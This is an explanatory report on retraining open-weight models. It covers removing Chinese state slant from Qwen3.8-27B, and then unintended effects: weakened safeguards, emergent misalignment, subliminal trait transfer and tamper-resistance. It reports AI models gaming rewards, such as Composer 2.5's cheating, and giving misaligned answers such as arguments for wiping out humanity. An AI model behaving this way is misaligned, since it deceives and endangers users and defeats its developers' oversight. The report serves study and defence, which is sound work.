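Here *x* is the prompt and *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of the answer. Suppose the base model starts its reply with an evasion 60% of the time and with the teacher's first word 10% of the time. Each update raises the 10% and so lowers the probability of everything else, including the evasion. Nous Research made 1,202 updates, each on 48 examples, and let all the language weights change but kept the part of the network that processes images fixed.

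The teacher was Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. Companies often forbid customers to train other models on their output, and using an open model avoided such terms. Nous Research had considered Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra but rejected it because of its record on Chinese topics. According to iXBT's *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, a Russian news report, Nous Research suspects that Nemotron picked up a Chinese slant from Chinese models used in its training. Yet only 0.6% of Nemotron's answers on the finished test repeated the Chinese state's account, a rate similar to those of the other American models.

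Thinking Machines began Inkling's post-training with data generated by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, according to *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (Weijin Research, 2026). Inkling does not seem to have adopted Kimi's political views, since it gave the Chinese state's account in just 0.3% of its answers.

CTGT, an American AI company, tested this kind of inheritance. It trained a model for financial work on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and asked both models about sensitive topics. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". CTGT tried only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship did not carry over. One possible reason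 is that training data about options pricing contains few political answers to copy.

On Nous Research's 803 prompts, the share of answers that adopted the Chinese state's account fell from 22% for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.9% for Arete-27B. The share fell most on freedom of expression, from 60% to 1%. The average factual score changed less, rising from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers can stop a model from repeating an official line, but it is a poor way to teach a small model every fact it never learned. On the factual score, an answer gets 0 if it states none of the required facts or contradicts any of them. Qwen3.8-27B had 359 such answers and Arete-27B still has 216. Only about 7 of Arete-27B's answers adopt the state's account, so at least 209 of these failures have some other cause, such as missing knowledge or a vague reply. Non-Chinese models have the same problem.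 Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is slightly larger, scored 2.58, below Arete-27B.

### What the training cost

A standard estimate puts the arithmetic for training at six operations per weight per token. Computing the output takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out the updates takes about twice as many. For Arete-27B this gives:

6 × 27 billion weights × 52.8 million tokens ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

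Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform at most about 989 trillion such operations a second at 16-bit precision. Training software rarely gets near that maximum, so 40% of it is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one chip would need about six hours. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the run would cost about $18.

*Arete-27B* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, explains that the 52.8 million tokens are two passes over about 26.4 million. The estimate therefore covers both passes of the successful run. A single H100 doesn't have enough memory to train all 27 billion weights in the ordinary way, so in practice the six hours are chip-hours divided among several chips.

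The estimate leaves out data preparation, failed runs and testing, which probably cost far more. Someone had to write or collect the prompts, run the teacher, decide which answers to accept and remove any prompts that overlapped with the test. Nous Research also had a language model grade more than 37,000 answers for its table of results, more than the number of training examples, and it paid people to do all this work. Anyone who reuses the published data can skip most of these expenses, so for them the $18 estimate is close to the real cost.

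Alibaba reported pretraining the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 680,000 times as many as Nous Research used for its retraining. Nous Research called its own cost "insignificant" by comparison, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*.

### Interpretic's weight edit and Hirundo's unlearning

A week before Arete-27B came out, the company Interpretic AI released its own altered version of Qwen3.8-27B. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) summarises Interpretic's model page. Interpretic describes the method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published no paper or code, so outsiders cannot tell which weights it changed or how it chose them.

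Interpretic tested the model in Chinese with questions from an academic study. On the 113 politically sensitive questions, a language model judged 98 of the original model's answers (86.7%) and 4 of the edited model's answers (3.5%) to be censored. The model page doesn't name the judge or mention any human checks of the grades. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be incorrect.

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs models for other organisations, applied unlearning to Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a programming model. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove one behaviour from a model while keeping its other abilities. In a common form, each update makes unwanted answers less likely, while training on ordinary tasks preserves the other abilities. Hirundo tested the original and retrained models on 500 of its own questions. By its count, the original gave censored,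 biased or propagandistic answers to 46.6% of them, and the retrained model to 4.0%. Hirundo was interested in a programming model's political answers partly because it had found that the security of the generated code varied with the client named in the prompt.

| | Arete-27B | Interpretic's model | Hirundo's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
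| Method | Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | Weight edit, details unpublished | Unlearning |
| What the maker counted | Answers adopting the Chinese state's account | Censored answers | Answers with censorship, bias or propaganda |
| Language of the questions | English | Chinese | Not stated by anoni.net |
| Before | 22% | 86.7% | 46.6% |
| After | 0.9% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Who measured | Nous Research | Interpretic | Hirundo |

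These rates cannot be used to rank the methods, because the questions, languages and definitions all differed. Nous Research and Interpretic started from the same released model, yet one measured a problem in 22% of the model's answers and the other in 86.7%. Interpretic, for example, would count a plain refusal as censorship, but Nous Research counts an answer as propaganda only if the judge can quote a phrase that adopts the official line. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication of either Interpretic's or Hirundo's figures.

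### The same methods can move a model in any direction

The error formula above contains only a prompt and an answer, and training makes the answer more likely whatever its content, political or otherwise. For each prompt, Nous Research's published file holds both Inkling's answer and Qwen's. Somebody could use the same formula and about the same amount of computing to train an American model on the Qwen column, which would move it towards the Chinese state's account.

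In 2023 David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, fine-tuned a commercial OpenAI model into what he called RightWingGPT. He later made LeftWingGPT. He trained each on roughly seven million tokens of magazine articles and book excerpts chosen for their politics, and each model's answers on political orientation tests matched the politics of its training text. These tests consist largely of multiple-choice questions about policy, so they don't establish how the models would have handled a long conversation or a request for a news summary.

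Later experiments tried other targets and measured more than a test score. Waight and colleagues moved an open-weight model towards the Chinese government's line by further pretraining it on articles alone, without questions or sample answers. In *Propaganda AI*, Min and colleagues trained an adapter on a small biased corpus so that a model took a particular stance whenever a certain concept came up, without needing an unusual code word to trigger it.

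Governments and companies also adapt models for their own audiences. iXBT mentions a Saudi chatbot designed for Muslim users and built on the ALLaM model, and a reported version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that declines certain requests. Retraining isn't always necessary. Waight and colleagues cite xAI's acknowledgement that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered the answers towards a particular political position.

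In related work, researchers plant false factual beliefs in models. Slocum and colleagues did this in *Believe It or Not* (October 2025) using synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model first writes many varied documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, that all treat a false claim as an established fact. The researchers then train the target model on these documents as in pretraining. The training documents don't include questions paired with the false answer, so if the model later gives that answer, it has inferred it from the documents.

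Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply the model absorbed such a claim. They checked whether it used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged or told to examine its own answer, and whether its internal activity resembled the activity for things it had learned in the ordinary way. Claims taught through synthetic documents often passed these checks, while those introduced by simple instructions in the prompt or direct edits to the weights did not. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile even after training on documents.

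The poor result for direct edits is a good reason to test an edited model with follow-up questions and challenges as well as the original list of questions. It doesn't refute Interpretic's figures, because an edit that stops a model from evading a question has to change less in the model than one that plants a new fact, provided the model already knows the answer.

### Whether such values are a thin, late layer

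Nous Research writes of the Chinese slant that "it is applied late, it is applied thin", and claims that training Arete-27B removed it without disturbing anything underneath. It concludes from this that the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away".

There is decent evidence that some of the behaviour is introduced late in training. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, but they occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so the knowledge must be in the weights. They also answer more truthfully when the tester leaves out the chat template. Without the template's markers, the input looks less like the conversations used in fine-tuning and more like pretraining text. Both results are consistent with a later stage of training having suppressed something the model had already learned.

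Experiments by Waight and colleagues show that pretraining text can also tilt a model's answers. So can the language of the question, even in models whose developers had no reason to praise the Chinese government. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen may well have been added late in training, but a habit of describing Chinese institutions warmly may come from millions of articles. Nobody has shown that this habit is separate enough from the rest of what the model learned for fine-tuning to remove it.

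The small amount of training needed to change a model's stated views is weak evidence that the layer is thin. Rozado changed a model's stated politics with fewer tokens than Nous Research used, and the politics he gave it were not already present beneath the old ones. If a little training can give a model views it never held, then the little training needed to replace a view does not show how deeply the old one was embedded. Stated views may always be easy to change.

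A hobbyist's experiment also counts against "one fine-tune away", at least in a literal sense, because training data that worked completely on one generation of Qwen did very little on the next. *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* documents an adapter trained to make Qwen3.8-27B answer truthfully on Chinese topics. The base model passed 10 of 18 such questions, and the retrained one passed 12. The same data had brought the earlier Qwen3.6 line to 18 out of 18. Attaching the old Qwen3.6 adapter to Qwen3.8 without new training also gave 12. The comparison is limited because 18 questions are very few and Nous Research changed every language weight instead of training an adapter.

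Nous Research's claim would have stronger support if the changes held in settings it did not train on, such as other languages. All of Arete-27B's training and test prompts were in English, and Nous Research has published no results in Chinese. SpeechMap, a public project that tests models on political questions, found in 2025 that Qwen3's censorship was most thorough in Chinese, present in English and patchy in Finnish, according to anoni.net. A good result in English may therefore be easier to get than one in Chinese. Interpretic's edit did work in Chinese, which gives the thin-layer claim some support, but without a published method it is hard to know why.

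Indirect questions and ordinary tasks matter as much as direct questions. If the slant is gone, Arete-27B should compare oolong teas without adding a statement about sovereignty, summarise a Taiwanese news article without changing its terms, and assess the risks of Chinese property companies as frankly as those of American ones. Semafor reports that financial firms worry about the last task in particular. Nous Research's prompts are direct questions about political subjects, and the company says in its post that it does not claim to have fixed every behaviour connected with the old viewpoint.

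The clearest evidence that retraining had not removed the old views would be the return of the old answers. Researchers have already found old refusals in a quantised copy of a smaller R1 1776 model, although the full-precision version did not show them. Further training offers a more precise check. A tester could train Arete-27B on something unrelated, such as recipes, and repeat the political questions after every few hundred examples. She could also count how many examples of the official line it takes to bring the old answers back, then do the same with a model that never gave them. If Arete-27B needs far fewer examples, the old behaviour was still in the weights, and Nous Research's training had only added a thin layer over it.

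No one has published that comparison for Arete-27B. The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning can cheaply replace a model's answers to direct English questions about Chinese politics. This is useful to an English-speaking company, but it is far from proof that none of the old viewpoint remains.

### Removing a bias or installing another

Perplexity describes its work as removing censorship, and Interpretic uses similar language. Nous Research announced that it wanted to reinforce Western values, an openly political aim. Both descriptions can apply to the same training run, and which fits better depends on the question the model is answering.

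"Removal" is a fair word when retraining corrects a model's answers on documented facts. An answer that denies the existence of detention camps in Xinjiang is wrong on the evidence, whatever the reader's politics, so retraining the model to report that evidence corrects an error. The rise in Arete-27B's factual score supports describing some of its changed answers this way, since each required fact came from a dated source and the judge did not know which model had written the answer.

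But Nous Research's test also covers subjects such as the state versus the free market, education and the environment. An answer counts as propaganda if it presents the official Chinese line as an equally valid account, even if it also states the facts. That rule makes sense for whether soldiers shot unarmed protesters, but less sense for how large a part the state should play in an economy, because reasonable people defend several answers to that question, including some that the Chinese government also gives. A model can improve its score on such questions by omitting views that a balanced textbook would include.

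The test also measures only one government's propaganda. An answer that repeated the American government's account of one of its own wars would not count. The fall from 22% to 0.9% therefore doesn't show whether the training made the model even-handed or biased it towards another government. Nothing published about Arete-27B suggests that it defends American policy uncritically, but its makers didn't test for that.

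Nous Research's choice of teacher fits poorly with its own argument. In its announcement, it complains that the leading laboratories "all share a remarkably similar worldview" and warns that AI systems with the same outlook may all fail in the same way. Yet it trained a Chinese model to answer like an American one, and counted it a success that the model's rate of propaganda now matched that of Western models. This gives users one more model with views they may prefer, but doesn't add a new viewpoint to those already available.

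Nous Research's earlier model, Hermes 3, left the choice of outlook to the host's system prompt. The Decoder reports that the laboratory described Hermes 3's alignment as neutral and trained the model on nearly 400 million tokens of example answers, more than seven times as many as for Arete-27B. Arete-27B has a default outlook that applies even when the host writes no system prompt. This suits a company that wants acceptable answers without extra work, but it also makes the laboratory's choices easier to overlook.

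Matched questions can show whether retraining removed a bias or added one better than a count of Chinese propaganda can. CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one about China and a similar one that did not mention it. A tester could do the same for Arete-27B by asking about press restrictions, surveillance, police violence and territorial claims in China, the United States, India and Saudi Arabia, with the wording as close as the facts allow. The training has removed a bias if the base model is evasive only about China and the derivative is equally frank about all four countries, but it has added one if the derivative is frank about China and newly evasive about the United States.

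A model's answers to questions about values can't be compared against a neutral score, so users depend more on what the developer discloses. Because Nous Research published its 34,878 pairs of answers, a customer who is uneasy about "Western values" can read what the model learned to say about markets or the environment and decide whether to accept it. Perplexity kept its training answers private, so a user of R1 1776 has to work out the model's views by asking it questions.

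## What retraining changes that nobody meant to change

When Nous Research retrained Qwen3.8-27B on political questions, it adjusted the same weights the model uses to summarise letters, write code and refuse dangerous requests. A language model doesn't have separate weights for each task, so training it on one can change how it performs the others.

The arithmetic of training shows how. For each weight, the software works out how fast the error on the new examples rises as that weight increases. The full list of these numbers is called the gradient, *g*. Each update moves the weights a small step, of size *η*, in the opposite direction. Let *h* be the same kind of list for an older behaviour, such as refusing to help with a poisoning. The error on that behaviour then changes by about

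change in old error ≈ −*η* (*g* · *h*)

The dot product *g* · *h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The old behaviour improves as a side effect if the sum is positive and gets worse if it is negative. Nothing corrects a decline, because the new data contain no examples of refusing.

### Harmless fine-tuning and safeguards

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the data contained nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Nearly all ordinary fine-tuning examples begin by helping, so they make the model more likely to begin that way in response to any request, and once it has begun it tends to continue. Another is that pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and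 further training moves the model back towards what it learned in pretraining.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how fine-tuning affects the safeguards of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. It scored their answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. Harmless fine-tuning raised the scores and reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards.

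The 0.35 describes a bad case, because for each kind of training the team tried 40 combinations of settings and reported the most harmful result that kept at least 90% of the model's score on a general test. A maker with ordinary settings may do less damage. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found almost no increase in misconduct in eight open-weight models fine-tuned on good answers from twelve datasets, with one pass through the data and small steps. So a maker can't tell from the data alone whether the safeguards survived.

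### Narrow bad examples and broad misconduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with undisclosed security holes. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers included advice to electrocute oneself or arguments for wiping out humanity. The effect is now called emergent misalignment, after the paper's title. In this field, "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what developers and users want.

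A model trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code after the team rewrote the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code for teaching. The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the effect.

How often misaligned answers appear depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, training one copy of each on secure code and another on insecure code, then had both copies complete 240 unfinished sentences. For one that began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that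 it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described making the person beg for their life before shooting them.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with over 200 billion weights, did so in each of the two runs. Three others became misaligned in one run. Training on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect and worsened the scores of all 12 models tested with it. That result is less surprising, because the test questions are about harm and safety, which are close to what the models learned from the medical examples.

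Smaller models can also change a lot when the examples are bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three fine-tunes on narrow medical, financial and sports datasets. They gave misaligned answers in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of 1,344 trials on other subjects. Domingues and colleagues used thirteen datasets that induce the effect and tested for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test prompts on the subject of the training, and expressed each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

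shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, gives a shift of 0.5. The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets.

| Model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift, deception | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 |
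| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 |

Size does not explain the order of the models Domingues and colleagues tested, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more vulnerable. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schreiber and Goldstein saw the jump above 200 billion weights with insecure code, and Domingues and colleagues tested no model that large. After training on insecure code, their smaller models gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but the longer test still showed more discrimination, with an average shift of 0.18. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so another run might change the order.

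Qwen3.8-27B, the base of Arete-27B, hardly changed when Domingues and colleagues trained it with adapters. They suspect that the adapters reached too little of the model, because they didn't modify the mechanism that replaces ordinary attention in 48 of its 64 layers. The result is reassuring only for similar training, and it may not carry over to Arete-27B, because Nous Research changed every language weight.

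Researchers disagree about why narrow examples have broad effects. Some think a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including villains, and that bad examples strengthen one of them. Others think it learns the intention the examples imply, which fits the finding that training on insecure code was harmless when the users in the examples openly asked for it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict its alignment scores afterwards. This suggests that the base model partly determines the outcome. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor properties of the training data also have large effects, and questions whether the training changes anything stable in the model.

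A maker can cause the effect without collecting bad examples. Schreiber and Goldstein review work in which training on reward hacking, the kind of cheating Cursor caught in Composer 2.5, also produced broad misconduct. The effect was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. In their coding experiments, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, a copy saved during training had at least 90% of the skill and no measurable misalignment. This worked in none of the medical runs, where the misconduct appeared too soon. Stopping early may also leave some of the problem hidden. Under prompts designed to provoke misconduct, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

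### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer may remove every bad example from the training data and still pass on the faults of the teacher model that generated it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded everything except digits and simple punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

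Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Betley's insecure code, had it write number lists, and threw out any list containing one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic experiment, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The team discarded 56% of the solutions for wrong answers or any hint of bad intent, but a student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

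The student and the teacher have to start from the same weights, or from weights that behave almost identically. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. Its output on some input then changes by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that still has the original weights now takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights move by

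*s* = *η* *JᵀJd*

and the overlap between the two movements is

*s* · *d* = *η* ‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, so whatever the input is about, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. A student with different starting weights would have a different *J*, and the overlap could be negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single small step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the theorem makes the effect plausible but does not predict its size.

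Makers of derivatives can easily meet this condition, for example by using one fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B to write training data for another, since both have the same starting weights. Belonging to the same model family is not enough. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, but not reliably between GPT-4.1 and its own smaller versions. Arete-27B's teacher, Inkling, came from another developer, so traits probably could not pass between them this way.

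Subliminal learning does occur in open-weight models, but it is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with adapters, not with full fine-tuning, and it was strongest at middle ranks. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. Training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves raised this to 50.4% with an adapter of rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. Even if the effect is an artefact of adapters, it still matters because adapters are so common.

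The system prompt mattered just as much. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the tester left out the system prompt that the model had seen in training. In an extreme case, Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The model chose the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default one, so a tester who used only the default prompt would have missed the change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire related traits instead of the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's trait can also miss a change.

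### Comparing the model before and after

A practical way to check for all three effects is what software engineers call a regression test. The tester runs a fixed set of prompts on both the base model and the retrained model, using the same settings, and compares the two answers to each prompt.

Totals alone can hide a change. Suppose a model answers 40 of 400 prompts badly both before and after training. If 25 answers got worse and 25 got better, the retrained model fails on 25 prompts that the base model answered well. Comparing answers prompt by prompt also helps separate real changes from chance. If *b* answers got worse and *c* got better, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(*b* + *c*). With 30 worse and 10 better, the difference is 20 and the chance level is about 6, so the training very probably did harm. Model output is partly random, so the tester should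 also run the base model twice to see how many answers change without any training.

A regression test only finds changes in the behaviours it covers. Domingues and colleagues compared their full test with Betley's eight questions and found that the short test tracked how much a model had changed overall (a rank correlation of 0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on the eight questions, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28 on the shift scale, of which sampling noise would account for only about 0.07. A regression test therefore needs separate questions for each behaviour that matters.

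The test also needs questions about ordinary skills. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest shift, lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. A changed system prompt can hide a trait, so the tester should repeat the questions with both the default prompt and the prompts the product will use.

Buyers can do all this themselves with open-weight models if they know which base model the maker started from, since they can download both it and the derivative. The maker can also train a second copy on good answers to the same prompts. If both copies get worse, the content of the bad answers isn't the cause.

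### Safety examples in the new data

Makers can also mix refusals and other examples of good conduct into the new data. The software then minimises a combined error:

total error = error on the new task + *λ* × error on the safety examples

The constant *λ* sets how much weight the safety examples receive. An update that damages refusals increases the safety term of the loss, and later updates correct the damage. Microsoft included 110,000 safety examples when it trained MAI-DS-R1. But the added examples directly protect only the behaviour they show, so examples of refusing to help with weapons may do nothing to stop a model from becoming more deceptive.

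The evidence on how well good examples work is mixed, and it comes mostly from attempts to repair a model after bad training. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model's misalignment score fell from 95 to 55 out of 100 after further harmless training, but its answer was still judgemental and relied on stereotypes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a handful of good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and repair the models repeatedly.

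Repairs can also leave misconduct that tests miss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three common countermeasures. All three reduced misconduct, but some of what remained appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless prompts. A repaired model could therefore pass a regression test with a few standard questions and still misbehave.

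### Whether the first developer can make safeguards last

Someone who wants to remove the safeguards will not take these precautions, so some researchers have tried to make the safeguards in released weights survive later training. One approach simulates tampering during safety training so that the model learns to keep refusing harmful requests after it has been tampered with. Papers that propose such methods often report that the safeguards withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers tested them, the best held for only several hundred steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

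Hossain and colleagues' own tests gave similar results. Five of their 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Under the most effective attack, all 21 reached a harmfulness score above 0.74, each keeping at least 90% of its general ability. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 18% on a general knowledge and reasoning test, compared with 45% for the unprotected one.

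Some defences were more useful against accidents. CRL lowered the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Booster, after the team tuned its settings, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps. An honest maker might therefore benefit from a base model with such a defence, even though it would not stop a determined attacker.

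If dangerous material is filtered out of the pretraining data, the model never learns it, so later training has less to bring back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, about 8% of the total. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities.

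The filtered models scored at chance level on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge answers without seeing the alternatives. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on that subject, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues ran these tests on their own models, and the questions measure knowledge related to weapons rather than the ability to make one.

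A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models answered well. A harness with web search could supply such text automatically. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. The team also added false documents about the subject to the training data, but this did not improve the protection and often raised the models' scores.

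Moonshot used filtering on a commercial scale for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. It removed data related to cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks. The Indian Express reported that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

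The previous model had scored 33 on the same test, according to Colville, an analyst who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made. Moonshot attributed the remaining gain to better general coding data. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rated K3.1 Pro the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity tests and found that it refused none of the questions on safety grounds. A developer can remove most virology from a general model without making it worse at history, but a model that understands software well can also find flaws in software.

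Filtering offers even less control over stated views. To stop anyone from training a model to call Taiwan a province of China, a developer would have to remove the information about Taiwan and Beijing's claims that the model needs to describe the dispute accurately. Filtering out examples of bad conduct doesn't seem to prevent later changes either. Tice and colleagues (also cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*) found that models pretrained on four mixtures of data all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand. Rozado changed a model's stated politics with about seven million tokens of training, while O'Brien's filtered models withstood 300 million tokens on a subject they had never learned.

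## How to establish what a derivative was built from

Comparing a model before and after retraining only works if the tester has the right base model. The derivative's maker may not have named it, or may have named the wrong one. A tester should start with what the maker has published, because it can be read in a minute, while other evidence of a model's origin takes hours of computing.

### The maker's statement and the licence notice

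The reliability of the base-model field on a model card depends partly on what the uploader gains from the answer. Harvey sells Tenet to American law firms, yet it named the Chinese model that Tenet is built on. Such a statement is probably true, because a company has little reason to falsely name a base model that might put customers off. An empty field is much less informative, because the uploader may have trained the model from scratch, forgotten to fill in the field or preferred not to answer.

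Licence notices are another clue. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which cover many open-weight models, let anyone change and sell the work, but copies must keep the original copyright notice. If a release contains another developer's notice, something in it probably came from that developer, though that may be only a few files of code and not the weights.

### Configuration files and the tokenizer

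In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a model with about 700 billion weights. According to the technology blog KOCPC, Rakuten called it "Japan's largest domestically developed high-performance AI model". Rakuten developed the model through GENIAC, a project backed by Japan's economy ministry, which also provided some of the computing power. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Rakuten did not name a base model and acknowledged only that it had built on the work of the open-source community.

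Less than a day after Rakuten released the model, users found the entry "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file. Other details matched DeepSeek V3, including the total size, the 37 billion weights used for each token and the context length of 128,000 tokens. The model card's suggested citation lists Rakuten Group as the only author (Rakuten, 2026).

The "deepseek_v3" entry is good evidence of the architecture but weaker evidence of where the weights came from, since a developer can copy a published design and train it from scratch. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models with the same Llama architecture, six of which had separate origins. Rakuten's own reference to open-source work makes it likely that the company reused DeepSeek's weights as well as the design. Anyone can check this by comparing the two sets of weights, which are both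 public.

A matching tokenizer is another clue to which base model a derivative was built from. A model learns a separate list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, so a maker who replaces the tokenizer has to retrain those numbers. Most makers of derivatives therefore keep the base model's tokenizer. But a developer can borrow a tokenizer for a model trained from scratch, so a match doesn't prove that one model was built from the other.

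### Identifiers that leak from a service

Users of a hosted model can't inspect its files, but they may still find a clue to its base in the requests an application sends to the server. These requests usually include a label specifying which model to run. Composer 2 launched on 19 March 2026 with its base undisclosed, and within a day a user identified the base after finding such a label, which referred to Kimi.

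Accounts differ on who discovered that Cursor had built its coding model on Kimi. eWeek credits users who spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model. Both report that Cursor then confirmed the base. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base from the start next time. Cursor did so when it announced Composer 2.5 in May.

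An identifier like this is persuasive because the company's own engineers wrote it for their own use. But it is easy to remove, so a tester who finds no such label has learned very little. If Cursor had called the model "composer-2-fast" throughout its systems, the traffic would have revealed nothing about the base model.

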